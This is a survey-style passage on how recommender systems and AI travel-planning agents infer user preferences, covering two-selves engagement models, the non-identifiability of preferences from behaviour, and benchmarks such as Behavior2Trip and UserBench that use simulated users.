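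While the reflective self is interested, each item brings $v$ and costs $W$. This stage lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the person can leave only when an item fails to grip the impulsive self. On average they consume another $p/(1-p)$ items, each of which costs $W$ and brings nothing. Adding the two stages gives the expected utility $S$ and the expected session length $T$:

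$$E[S] = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p} \qquad E[T] = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

The reflective self anticipates all this before opening the app. If the expected utility is negative, the person stays away.

With $W = 1$, $v = 1.5$, $q = 0.8$ and no moreish content ($p = 0$), the average session is 5 items long and has a utility of 2.5. If engineers change the ranking in a way that happens to raise $p$ to 0.5, the average session lengthens to 6 items, but its utility falls to 1.5. At $p = 0.7$, the average session is 7.3 items long and has a utility of 0.17, and just above $p = 0.71$ the person quits.

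Now suppose the engineers had found content that kept the reflective self interested for longer, raising $q$ and leaving $p$ at zero. The same session lengths would go with rising utility:

| Average session length | Utility if moreishness ($p$) rises | Utility if lasting interest ($q$) rises |
|---|---|---|
| 5 items | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 items | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 7.3 items | 0.17 | 3.7 |

The platform observes only the left-hand column. In either case, a well-meaning team running an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to random groups of users, would see sessions grow from 5 items to 6 and keep the change.

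Recording every session length instead of the average would still not be enough to determine utility. In this model, swapping the values of $p$ and $q$ leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged, because the two stages trade places. If $v$ is 4, a feed with $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.8$ gives a utility of 14 per session, and a feed with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$ gives 2, even though session lengths on both feeds have the same distribution, with an average of 6 items.

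When only $p$ changes, sessions keep getting longer until the person leaves, so engagement peaks at the value of $p$ where expected utility falls to zero. The platform would see steady growth and then a sudden departure. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to people who use a service heavily and then go "cold turkey" by deleting their accounts.

Moreishness can also come with enjoyment. If $v$ in the example rises by the same amount as $p$, utility rises from 2.5 to about 4.0 at $p = 0.55$, then falls to zero at $p = 0.87$. Sessions lengthen throughout, so higher engagement indicates higher utility only up to the peak.

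Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the most engaging content differs from the content that is best for the user, the engaging content is either more moreish or holds interest for longer while giving less value per item, as with a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

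### From media to shopping

The model concerns media use, and parts of it fit hotel booking badly. Someone spending €400 on a room has to enter card details and usually has time to think, so they are less likely to book on impulse than to watch another video on impulse. People also seldom enjoy spending time on a travel site for its own sake, and a longer search may just mean that the results were poor.

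A system trained only on behaviour cannot measure the gap between what people do and what they would endorse on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence of inconsistent preferences in grocery shopping, charitable giving and choosing films. On a travel site, this gap seems more likely to arise with small extras, such as a seat upgrade at the checkout, than with the hotel itself.

The length of a results page may matter too. In an extended version of the model, the user chooses from $d$ options, each with probability $p$ of tempting the impulsive self, so the chance that at least one does is $1-(1-p)^d$. If $p$ is 5%, that chance is 23% for a list of five and 87% for a list of forty. Longer lists also contain better options, so shortening them is not always an improvement. But a platform that chooses the length that maximises engagement will tend to show more options than is best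 for the user, although Kleinberg and colleagues constructed an exception.

Mistakes in travel are also hard to undo. Shoppers can often return a sweater, but they can't recover the time spent crossing a city to a disappointing restaurant. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) therefore defines the benefit of a recommendation as enjoyment minus the cost of getting there. It also warns against assuming that people who behave alike benefit alike, as collaborative filtering might suggest, because two people who visit the same places may differ in how much travel they think an outing is worth.

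Uğurel and Yabe propose that a system recommend an outing only if it is likely enough to leave the person better off than not going. An alternative rule allows the recommendation only if the expected regret is small compared with choosing the best option the person could have found alone. Otherwise the system should suggest something safer or nothing. Either rule would limit the harm from an uncertain estimate of the person's preferences, but both still require such an estimate.

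All of this assumes that people are divided in this way. *Recommended Selves* (2026) cites an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who let people set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Although they were not paid to do so, 78% set binding limits and kept using them through the final weeks. People content with their own behaviour would have little reason to set such limits.

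But some choices that look impulsive have another cause. A shopper may take a small discount today over a larger voucher next month because they doubt the voucher will arrive. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) describes a standard economic test that distinguishes temptation from uncertainty by moving both options into the future. Someone who orders crisps over fruit for tonight, but fruit over crisps for next week, was probably giving in to temptation. If they order crisps for both dates, they may just prefer crisps. A shop that delivers on different dates could look for this pattern in its records, though people's plans for tonight and next week may differ for other reasons.

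### The same choices, opposite preferences

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, an assumption that no record of behaviour could confirm. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some such assumption is unavoidable. They divide an account of a person into a *reward function*, which specifies how much the person wants each outcome, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour.

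Armstrong and Mindermann give this observer every advantage, including perfect knowledge of what the person would do in any situation. Even so, every possible reward function fits the behaviour, as long as the observer is free to choose the planner. Consider a traveller who always books quiet guesthouses. Here are three complete explanations:

- The traveller wants quiet and is good at getting it.
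- The traveller hates quiet and always picks what they want least.
- The traveller wants nothing in particular and books quiet places out of fixed routine.

All three predict the same bookings, past and future, so more bookings cannot favour one over another.

When several theories fit the data, the usual remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. The perverse traveller is about as simple as the sensible one on that measure, because turning one into the other takes only two minus signs, one on the reward function and one on the planner, which cancel out.

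Preferring the simplest explanation may even favour the wrong one. A believable account of the traveller would include how much a countdown timer rushes them and how much they underestimate the cost of breakfast, and these details make the program longer. "They want exactly what they do" is much shorter and fits the behaviour just as well. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such empty explanations are among the simplest available, given a reasonable programming language. They argue, but do not prove, that the believable ones are more complex.

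They also give an example in which both readings are plausible. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, a full house of kings and tens. Only a pair of tens in Bob's hand would beat it, but he has been playing with great confidence. Alice calls. She may want his money and think he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be attracted to him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and think his confidence means he will. In this hand the two motives are exact opposites, yet either would lead her to call. Watching Alice in other games would help in practice, but only because observers bring their own assumptions about how people behave.

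The theorem matters more for choosing between plausible explanations than for ruling out ones nobody would seriously suggest, such as that the traveller hates quiet and books it by mistake every time. Suppose a traveller always takes the cheapest flight, at six in the morning. Their booking history would be the same whether they care about money more than sleep or forget each time how tired they will be. If a flight at ten costs €20 more, an agent that accepts the first explanation should book the one at six, and an agent that accepts the second should at least mention the later one.

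People can work out what their friends want, and often agree with one another about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. A shopping system needs such assumptions too, whether or not its designers write them down. For example, a system that shows someone a manipulative advert and then infers from their purchase that they like the product relies on the assumption that people buy only what they want.

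*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the methods that economists and computer scientists use to infer preferences from sequences of choices. With all of these methods, several reward functions can explain the same behaviour, even if researchers assume that people choose rationally. The methods can still be useful. In one example from the survey, a model of route preferences fitted to 110 million Google Maps trips improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Driving to a known destination is a favourable case, though, because most people want roughly the same things from a route and have had plenty of practice choosing one.

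### Inferring the mistakes as well

A system that doesn't know how people err can try to estimate their errors and preferences together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) estimates both for a character walking around a small grid of restaurants. The character may hold false beliefs, such as thinking that a closed noodle shop is open. It may also discount the future *hyperbolically*, so that a reward loses much of its appeal with a short delay and little more with each further delay. In the paper's example, a reward $d$ days away is worth $1/(1+d)$ of its full value. Someone who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23).

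In this study, Alice, a character on the grid, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and gives in to a temptation she did not foresee. Beth has the same tastes but knows her own weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. Her detour is informative because it would make little sense for someone who simply preferred doughnuts. Shoppers do similar things when they unsubscribe from a shop's sale emails or delete its app.

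Evans and colleagues then gave their program three trips by one character, who ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the long route. A method that assumes people choose what they like, apart from random slips, infers a preference for doughnuts. The program put the probability that the character preferred the café at 0.59. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% thought the character preferred the café, with a margin of error of seven points.

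The result shows that a system can avoid treating the most frequent choice as the favourite. But 0.59 is not much better than chance, and 54% is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. Agreement with human judges is also a weak standard, because the character had no real preferences to check against. In another experiment, where people did not know whether the character knew the area, explanations based on ignorance or simple preference came out ahead of temptation. A booking site likewise seldom has data on which hotels a customer had heard of.

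Armstrong and Mindermann's result also applies to this method. Evans and colleagues decided in advance which errors were possible and how likely random slips were. The program chose only among the explanations they had allowed, and its estimate changes when those assumptions change.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts that behaviour alone cannot reveal what people want, and looks at learning people's habits from tasks where their goals are known. Earlier researchers, for instance, used the fact that drivers want to avoid obstacles to estimate how skilled they were. A travel company could ask volunteers to find the cheapest room within ten minutes' walk of a station and record what they miss. It would then have to assume that people make the same mistakes when they shop for themselves.

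The way people choose also changes as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling human behaviour assumed it stays fixed. A first-time visitor to Lisbon may try three neighbourhoods before finding one they like, so their early bookings are better evidence of what they were curious about than of what they prefer.

### Adding a little evidence from outside the log

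In the two-selves model, asking some users how many items they wanted to see can distinguish cases that session length alone cannot. In the example with $p = 0.7$, users wanted 5 items on average and saw 7.3. The extra 2.3 items equal $p/(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.7$. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising this unwanted use, because someone who never visits has none.

With $p = 0.7$, a seven-item session leaves the user about 0.2 worse off on average, while a twenty-item session leaves them about 1.7 better off, because very long sessions usually happen when the reflective self stays interested. A platform that surveyed people after each session could find its longest sessions among the most satisfying and decide to lengthen every session, even though the rise in $p$ from 0 to 0.7 had cut average utility from 2.5 to 0.17. It would be better to compare satisfaction before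 and after a change to the platform.

Some useful evidence needs no survey:

- If sessions lengthen while fewer people visit, the content may have become more moreish.
- If many people leave when the app suggests a break, the impulsive self was probably keeping them there.
- If autoplay raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably the more moreish.

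A shop could use returns and cancellations in a similar way, since sending something back usually takes more thought than clicking on it. Airbnb already does a little of this by counting only uncancelled bookings.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan recommend comparing automatic behaviour with deliberate behaviour, and describe an audit of Facebook that did this. The Feed ranked posts lower when they came from friends of a different ethnicity than the user, even after the auditors accounted for the user's interest in the content. But when the auditors asked users which posts they wanted to see, users valued posts from friends of their own and other ethnicities about equally. The tool that suggests new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. So data from the same company can reflect different preferences, depending on how much thought people gave to each click.

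A survey does not have to cover everyone. If a sample of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's pantry owners showed that 50-year-olds regret eating more than a handful of Doritos a week while teenage athletes don't mind, the maker could apply that finding to similar customers. This assumes that the surveyed customers resemble the others and that their answers are accurate. People may describe the person they would like to be, and if a preference is not yet formed, asking about it may help to form it.

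### Steering the system from the user's side

Users can also try to correct the inference themselves, by ignoring things they find tempting but don't want more of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) calculates how far ahead they must plan for this to be worthwhile. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to engage with a suggestion, and the impulsive self decides for how long. The system tries to maximise engagement and updates its estimate of the user after each response.

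Let $r(b)$ be the value to the user of the better kind of suggestion and $r(a)$ the value of the tempting kind. If users with this taste are too few to change what the system shows by default, refusing the tempting kind pays only for someone whose planning horizon is longer than

$$\frac{r(b)}{r(b)-r(a)}$$

Suppose a traveller values guesthouse suggestions at 10 and resort deals at 8, but lingers over the resorts. Turning down a resort deal loses 8 now and gains 2 on each later suggestion, so the traveller breaks even after four more suggestions. The formula also counts the current suggestion, so it gives a horizon of 5. A traveller who looks further ahead than that can get the site to show guesthouses, while one who looks less far ahead keeps opening the resort deals and so keeps getting them. If the resort deals were worth 9, the horizon would be 10; if they were worth 5, it would be 2.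 Travellers therefore need to look furthest ahead when the tempting option is almost as good as the other, though they also gain less from steering the site in that case.

Steering can be easier when the signal takes a little effort to send. Suppose the site adds a "not interested" button that is slightly tedious to use. Someone who enjoys the resort deals would not bother to press it, so pressing it is good evidence of a different taste. The traveller no longer has to refuse every resort deal to show that preference. If people spend half as long on guesthouses as on resorts and the effort of pressing the button is set at 0.5, the horizon in Shirali's formula falls from 5 to 3.25.

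These horizons are theoretical, and nobody has yet measured how far ahead shoppers plan in this sense. The model also assumes that the system has accurate information about how each type of user behaves and that users know what is good for them. A traveller who has not realised that they dislike large hotels would not know which suggestions to refuse. Users can steer the system only by responding to a series of suggestions, so a traveller cannot steer an agent that books a room on its first inference.

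## Travel-planning tests with simulated users

An agent that books a room on its first inference about a user's preferences needs that inference to be right. Tests with simulated users can measure how often such inferences are correct, because researchers hide a set of preferences from the agent and then compare its plan with them. Travel suits these tests well because a short request leaves many details unspecified, and a computer can check much of the plan against prices, timetables and opening hours.

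### Planning from past behaviour

*Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could plan a trip from a traveller's past behaviour without asking questions. Each of its 11,400 cases pairs a request, such as three days in Beijing, with a history of clicks, saves and bookings, 39.8 actions long on average. Easy cases have about 14 actions and involve preferences in one category, while hard cases have about 67 actions and involve preferences in all four: hotels, attractions, food and transport. The researchers used 9,000 cases for training and 2,400 for testing.

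The agent works in a sandbox, a closed copy of a travel platform with about 80,000 real places in 24 Chinese cities, plus flights, trains and weather. It has nine tools, including searches for hotels and restaurants and a route finder. It must deliver a day-by-day itinerary with places, times, prices and transport.

Each plan is then checked against up to 32 constraints. Twenty-two are *commonsense constraints*, which are the same for everyone. For example, the places must exist and be open, each day needs three meals, no restaurant may appear twice, and local transport may take at most two hours a day. The other ten are *user preference constraints*, such as the hotel's star rating, the type of food, how far the traveller is willing to walk, and the budget.

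In one published example, a traveller's history includes Hunan restaurants and luxury hotels. B2T-Agent, a planner built by Cheng, Shan and colleagues, inferred a liking for spicy food and five-star hotels, then planned a Chongqing hotpot lunch, a visit to the Forbidden City and a night at a JW Marriott. The hotel follows directly from the history, but the lunch depends on a guess about what the traveller liked in the Hunan restaurants. Hotpot is a good choice if it was the chillies but the wrong cuisine if it was Hunan cooking, and the researchers' list of food preferences has separate entries for the two.

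### How B2T-Agent learns

B2T-Agent is a version of Qwen3, a family of open-weight models from April 2025, in sizes of 8 and 14 billion parameters. At each step it can call a tool, read or write a note in its memory, reason in text, or deliver the plan. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a formula scores each attempt:

$$R_{\text{total}} = P_{\text{action}} + R_{\text{format}} \cdot (R_{\text{CC}} + R_{\text{UPC}})$$

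$P_{\text{action}}$ is −1 if any tool or memory call returned an error and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the plan has the right structure and 0 otherwise. $R_{\text{CC}}$ and $R_{\text{UPC}}$ are the scores for the commonsense and preference constraints. If both run from 0 to 1 and a plan with the right structure scores 0.6 and 0.4, its reward is 1.0 if every call worked and 0 if any failed. A plan with the wrong structure gets no credit for its contents.

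The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares several attempts at the same request and makes the better ones more likely. It adjusts the model only on text the model wrote, not on text the tools returned. The share of the smaller agent's plans that met every constraint fell from 4.75% to 3.79% when the researchers included the tools' text, and to 4.21% when they removed the memory instead.

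The reward uses the same two sets of constraints as the test, so training also teaches the agent rules specific to the test. Cheng, Shan and colleagues point out that a model can learn the commonsense constraints as fixed patterns because they never change, whereas preferences differ from user to user. The preference scores are therefore better evidence of how well an agent uses a user's history.

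The training did improve planning on TravelPlanner, a 2024 benchmark in which users state their requirements and nothing has to be inferred from behaviour. The smaller B2T-Agent met every constraint in 9.0% of cases, compared with 1.5% for GPT-4.1.

### Two scores for the same plans

Results on the hard cases vary enormously with the measure:

| Agent | Valid structure | Commonsense checks met | Preference checks met | Every constraint met | Passed by a language-model judge |
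|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (April 2025) | 97.8% | 33.5% | 22.2% | 0.5% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 97.0% | 34.1% | 31.8% | 0.5% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on worked examples | 61.5% | 55.2% | 33.2% | 0.3% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained as B2T-Agent | 97.4% | 59.4% | 41.2% | 5.0% | 74.3% |

B2T-Agent met every constraint in 40 of its 800 plans for hard cases (5.0%), compared with four plans (0.5%) for GPT-4.1. Yet the judge passed nearly three-quarters of B2T-Agent's plans.

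Much of the gap arises because a plan fails if it misses a single check. A planner that met each of the 22 commonsense constraints 90% of the time, with independent failures, would meet all 22 in about 10% of its plans. B2T-Agent met individual constraints 59.4% of the time on average.

Some of the failures would not bother many travellers. A plan breaks the rules if it schedules hotel check-in for 5 p.m., because check-in must be after 6 p.m., or if it leaves two and a half hours free after lunch. A judge can overlook such violations, and Cheng, Shan and colleagues attribute the judge's higher scores to its tolerance of variations in the output.

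But the judge must also have passed plans that missed preferences. It passed 74.3% of B2T-Agent's plans, while all the agent's plans together met only 41.2% of the preference checks. Even if every rejected plan had met none of its checks, the passed plans would have met only about 55% on average (41.2 ÷ 0.743), assuming a similar number of checks per plan. The 74.3% therefore cannot mean that three-quarters of these travellers would have got what they wanted. The paper does not include the judge's instructions, so it is unclear what a plan needed to pass.

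The share of preference checks met is probably the most informative figure. B2T-Agent met 41.2% of them, and GPT-4.1 met 22.2%. The figures for meeting every constraint also contain an error. On medium cases, the published results show GPT-4.1 meeting every constraint in 7.0% of plans but all the commonsense constraints in only 3.0%, which is impossible.

GPT-4.1 was 16 months old when the study appeared in August 2026. Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025), which generated the simulated behaviour, was newer than any of the models tested. AI travel agents now on sale can use much newer models, so the 0.5% figure is a poor guide to how they would perform.

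### What the history replaced

The researchers tested how much the history contributed by removing it. They gave the smaller B2T-Agent only the request, and GPT-4.1 played a user who answered questions and gave feedback as the agent revised its plan. Without these exchanges, almost no plan met every constraint. The agent needed about two rounds of questions on easy cases, three on medium cases and five on hard ones to match the results it achieved with the history. The cases averaged 1.0, 2.3 and 4.0 categories of preference, respectively, so the history saved roughly one round per category, plus one extra round per case.

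Travellers would welcome five fewer rounds of questions, but even with the history, this agent met every constraint in only 4.3% of hard cases. The five rounds brought it up to that same level, which is far below what most travellers would accept. The agent had also been trained to plan from histories, and one trained to ask questions might have needed fewer rounds.

### Behaviour written to match

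The requests and the categories of preference came from the logs of a large Chinese travel platform, but the behaviour was simulated. The researchers drew a combination of preferences from a list of 14 attributes, and GPT-4.1 discarded combinations it found implausible. Gemini 3 Flash then played the user, choosing from a pool of places, only some of which matched the preferences. Its instructions allowed it to click on any place but to save or book only those that matched. DeepSeek-R1 scored each case, partly on whether the saves and bookings fitted the preferences, and the researchers kept only cases with full marks.

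In these histories, a booking is always reliable evidence of preference, so an agent could ignore every click and work from the bookings alone. Real bookings are less reliable, since people may stay at a chain hotel because their employer is paying, or at a resort because their children chose it. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can reveal preferences only when combined with an assumption about how people choose. The simulation uses a very convenient assumption, that people save and book only what they like. Its results can show how well an agent plans from such behaviour, but not whether real behaviour reveals preferences as clearly.

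The plausibility filter also makes inference easier by screening out unusual travellers. The instructions to GPT-4.1 give examples of profiles to treat as implausible, including a low earner who prefers luxury hotels and a 70-year-old backpacking alone on a tight budget. Such travellers exist, and a system that relies on what similar customers do is especially likely to misjudge them.

The agents did badly even on easy cases, which have preferences in only one category and no misleading clicks. B2T-Agent met only 27.9% of the preference checks on these cases, and GPT-4.1 met 17.7%. With evidence this clear, applying a preference across a whole itinerary was probably harder than recognising it, partly because some checks are strict. The price-level check, for example, requires every item in the plan to fall within the traveller's range.

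### Hints in conversation

People also reveal their preferences indirectly when they talk. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could draw out such hints and act on them. GPT-4o plays a user who asks for help with two to four parts of a trip, such as a flight and a hotel, and never states a preference outright. A user who wants a direct flight might say that their schedule is tight and they like to keep travelling time short. The researchers prepared 902 such hints for 82 preferences.

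The agent has 20 turns to search, talk to the user or submit an answer. Each part of the trip has 18 options. Three satisfy all the user's preferences, ten violate at least one, and five are irrelevant or absurd, like a 1,000-hour flight for $1 million. The cheapest suitable option scores 1, the other two suitable options score 0.8, and everything else scores 0. The final score is the average over the parts of the trip. For example, an agent that picks the best flight, a suitable but more expensive hotel and an unsuitable restaurant scores (1 + 0.8 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.6.

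In the main test, the agent may submit one option for each part of the trip. In an easier version it may submit several, and only the best one counts.

| Model | Score with several answers | Score with one answer | Preferences found by asking (one-answer test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 0.71 | 0.33 | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | 0.67 | 0.32 | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | 0.61 | 0.31 | 26% |
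| Qwen3-32B (April 2025) | 0.41 | 0.21 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 0.39 | 0.21 | 19% |

Across all eleven models, which date from 2024 and 2025, the average score was 0.40 when a model could submit several answers and 0.22 when it could submit only one, a drop of about 46%. The easier, several-answer version resembles a recommender that shows a shortlist, and the main, single-answer test resembles an agent that has to book something. GPT-4o's shortlist contained a suitable option 73% of the time, but its single answer was suitable only 36% of the time. GPT-4o found only 13% of the preferences by asking when it could submit several answers, compared with 24% when it could submit one, so the longer list did not reflect a better understanding of the user. Qian and colleagues conclude that the higher scores came more from guessing and covering many options.

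They also report that answers matched all of the user's wishes only 20% of the time on average. The closest figure in their detailed results is 22%, which counts each flight or hotel separately, so the share of whole trips that matched was probably lower. A random pick from the 13 options that were neither irrelevant nor absurd would be suitable 23% of the time. The average model did no better, although some models may have failed before they had any options to choose from, for instance by never making a valid search.

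In the main test, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, found only 26% of the preferences by asking. Scores were low partly because of the simulated user's script. If an agent asks whether the user has any preferences for the car, the user replies that the question is too vague. If it asks about a particular feature, the user gives at most one hint. After three turns without a useful question, the user volunteers a hint, but that doesn't count as found by asking. A real traveller who heard the vague question might well say they wanted something small and automatic, so these models would probably learn more from a cooperative person.

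The models still made poor use of the conversation. The scoring did not penalise questions, so under the ask-or-act rule an agent should have kept asking while the answers were useful. Many models guessed early instead, and allowing more turns did not reliably raise their scores. Scores fell when several preferences concerned the same item, such as four requirements for one hotel. Claude Sonnet 4 found more preferences than GPT-4o but scored slightly lower, which again suggests that agents can learn a preference and fail to act on it.

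### Asking the traveller

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, built a test from requests people made on Amap, Alibaba's map service, between August and November 2025. The preferences also came from Amap's data, though a language model made them less specific to protect privacy and invented other details, such as the user's gender and family. The researchers wanted 500 requests that required conversation, so they had Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 try each candidate three times. A request qualified if the models asked a follow-up question in all six attempts.

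GPT-4.1 then played the user. DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) scored 82.8 out of 100 in these conversations, GPT-5.1 (November 2025) scored 71.3 and GPT-4.1 (April 2025) scored 65.6. A judge model marked each conversation for planning, use of information, presentation and the quality of the agent's questions. None of these marks measures how many hidden preferences the final answer satisfied, so the scores aren't comparable with the much lower ones in UserBench. The judge was a reasonable substitute for human markers, since its marks differed from theirs by an average of 0.52 on a five-point scale, while the human markers differed from one another by 0.48.

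The benchmark also has 100 requests that the agent cannot fulfil because it lacks a tool, necessary information or a clear instruction. DeepSeek-V3.2, which did best in conversation, recognised only 51% of them, while GPT-5.1 recognised 80%. If an agent can spend money, failing to detect missing information could do more harm than asking a clumsy question.

A system can also ask its questions in a separate stage before planning. In *Plan Your Travel and Travel with Your Plan*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a "travel consultant" agent that asks about six topics: length of stay, who is travelling, types of attraction, how many attractions to fit in, transport and special requirements. It adapts the questions to the destination and the traveller, then writes a profile for the user to check and correct. A second agent asks about hotels, including whether the traveller would rather stay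 in one place or move around.

The main experiments evaluate the finished plans instead of the questions. In the Travel-Sim benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) plays a traveller who follows the plan, loses and regains stamina along the way, and rates each stop, each day and the whole trip. In one run, an elderly couple who like a relaxed pace reach Beijing with 4.5 points of stamina. They recover by resting at their hotel and having lunch, but after four hours around the Shichahai lakes they are down to 0.9. They skip the planned hotpot dinner and go back to the hotel, a problem that a checklist of meals and opening hours would not have exposed.

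The number of hidden preferences matters too, as Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, found in tests that included travel, shopping and medical questions. An assistant asks one question per turn, for up to ten turns, and drafts an answer after each. The conversation ends in success as soon as a judge decides that a draft satisfies every hidden preference. The headline success rates run from 32% to 98%, and some individual results were lower. GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) had these success rates:

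| Subject | One hidden preference | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 100% | 97% | 93% |
| Restaurants on a trip | 90% | 40% | 40% |
| Shopping | 63% | 43% | 27% |

Each figure comes from only ten simulated users, with three runs each. The other three models were also small and date from late 2023 to late 2024.

One conversation shows how an assistant can waste questions. The simulated user wanted restaurants in Mumbai and avoided spicy food. Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) asked about cuisine, then regions of India, then dishes from one region, then festivals, and asked about dietary restrictions only on the fifth turn. GPT-4o-mini asked broader questions and reached dietary restrictions on the third. The user also behaved oddly, saying it was excited to try dishes from Maharashtra and not mentioning spice until the assistant asked about diet. A person who cannot eat spicy food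 would probably bring it up as soon as someone suggested regional Indian cooking.

The judge, GPT-4o, is another weak point. Three newer models reviewed its work and, by majority vote, rated it as having followed its instructions in 74% of conversations. A conversation ends as soon as the judge passes a draft, so the judge has up to ten chances to pass a bad one. If it had a 5% chance of passing each bad draft, independently on each turn, it would pass one in about 40% of conversations where all ten drafts would be bad.

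In a separate test on summarising documents, Tsaknakis and colleagues let the simulated user comment on drafts as well as answer questions. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 64–80%, depending on the type of document, to 98–100%. The researchers consider such active users unrealistic because people rarely put in that much effort. But Viappiani and colleagues, and Saracay and colleagues, found that real people express more preferences when they have suggestions or examples to react to. Showing travellers an early draft itinerary may therefore be a practical way to learn what they want.

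### What "implicit" means in each test

The researchers describe what they are testing as implicit or latent preferences, but the simulated user's situation differs from one test to another:

| Test | How the agent can learn a preference | Kind of unstated preference |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior2Trip | From clicks, saves and bookings | Known but unsaid, or held but never put into words; the design does not separate them |
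| UserBench | From indirect answers to specific questions | Known but unsaid |
| Beyond Itinerary Planning | By questioning a user who has a profile | Known but unsaid |
| Plan Your Travel and Travel with Your Plan | By asking about set topics, then showing a profile to correct | Mostly known but unsaid |
| Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences? | From truthful answers, one question at a time | Known but unsaid |

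Cheng, Hu and colleagues define implicit preferences as ones the user knows but the assistant cannot observe without asking. Two other papers describe unstated preferences more broadly than they test them. Qian and colleagues write about people who make a request before they have fully worked out their goals, and whose intentions develop during the conversation. In their test, though, the preferences are set before the first message, and the simulated user only reveals them. Tsaknakis and colleagues mention information that may be subconscious, but their simulated user can report every preference when the assistant asks the right question.

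Researchers could write a simulated user who dislikes large hotels without realising it. This user would give a wrong or empty answer when asked about hotel size, but would show the dislike when reacting to an example hotel. An agent that relied on questions would fail such a test even if it asked about everything.

None of the five tests covers preferences that a traveller has not yet formed, such as a first-time visitor's view of food tours. Travel-Sim comes closest because its simulated traveller judges the trip afterwards, but the researchers wrote the traveller's tastes into its profile before the trip began.

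### How closely simulated users resemble people

Even for known preferences, the scores are useful only if simulated users behave enough like real ones. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 language models playing users on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models gave more information at the start than people did, pushed back less when a conversation went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably.

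Test results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and with several models playing the user. Changing the user model shifted an agent's success rate by up to nine percentage points. Simulations underestimated how well agents did with real people on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. They were least accurate for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. If travel tests are equally sensitive to the choice of user model, the order of the top three models in UserBench means little, since only about two points separate them.

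Designers of travel tests often prevent the simulated user from being too helpful. In *GroupTravelBench* (2026), an agent plans for several people in a group chat. The simulated users are not allowed to volunteer preferences. They speak only in set situations, such as when the agent addresses them or a proposal conflicts with a strong preference, and some refuse to compromise. The limits on speaking keep users from simply telling the agent what they want, but can make the task harder than it would be with real people, who volunteer all kinds of information.

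Favouritism by the simulated user is harder to rule out. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) examines four sets of checks for simulated users, and all four missed a user that gave one agent more favourable feedback, even though this bias changed the agents' scores and rankings. In UserBench, GPT-4o played the user and also had the highest score as an agent. In Travel-Sim, Gemini 2.5 Pro played the traveller and was also one of the planners. Using one model in both roles does not show bias, and UserBench scores the final choice against a fixed answer key, but using a different model for each role would remove the doubt about whether a model favours itself.

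Yang and colleagues had three people review their simulated traveller's ratings and change any they disagreed with. The reported agreement was 92%, though seeing the ratings first probably made the reviewers more likely to accept them. Their corrections lowered the average in all five categories and reduced the overall score from 81.4 to 75.0. The rating for cost fell most, from 87.6 to 74.5, because the simulated traveller bought too many expensive souvenirs and sometimes added up its spending wrongly.

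Some tests from 2026 rely less on the language model that simulates the user and demand more of the agent. In *Trip+* (2026), the hidden requirements change during the conversation, and the agent has to choose the right type of response at each turn. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), a hidden profile determines all the simulated user's answers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) only puts them into words. The agent can ask questions or show the user one or two itineraries. It then has to submit conditions that separate the itineraries the user would accept from those the user would reject, including itineraries they never discussed.

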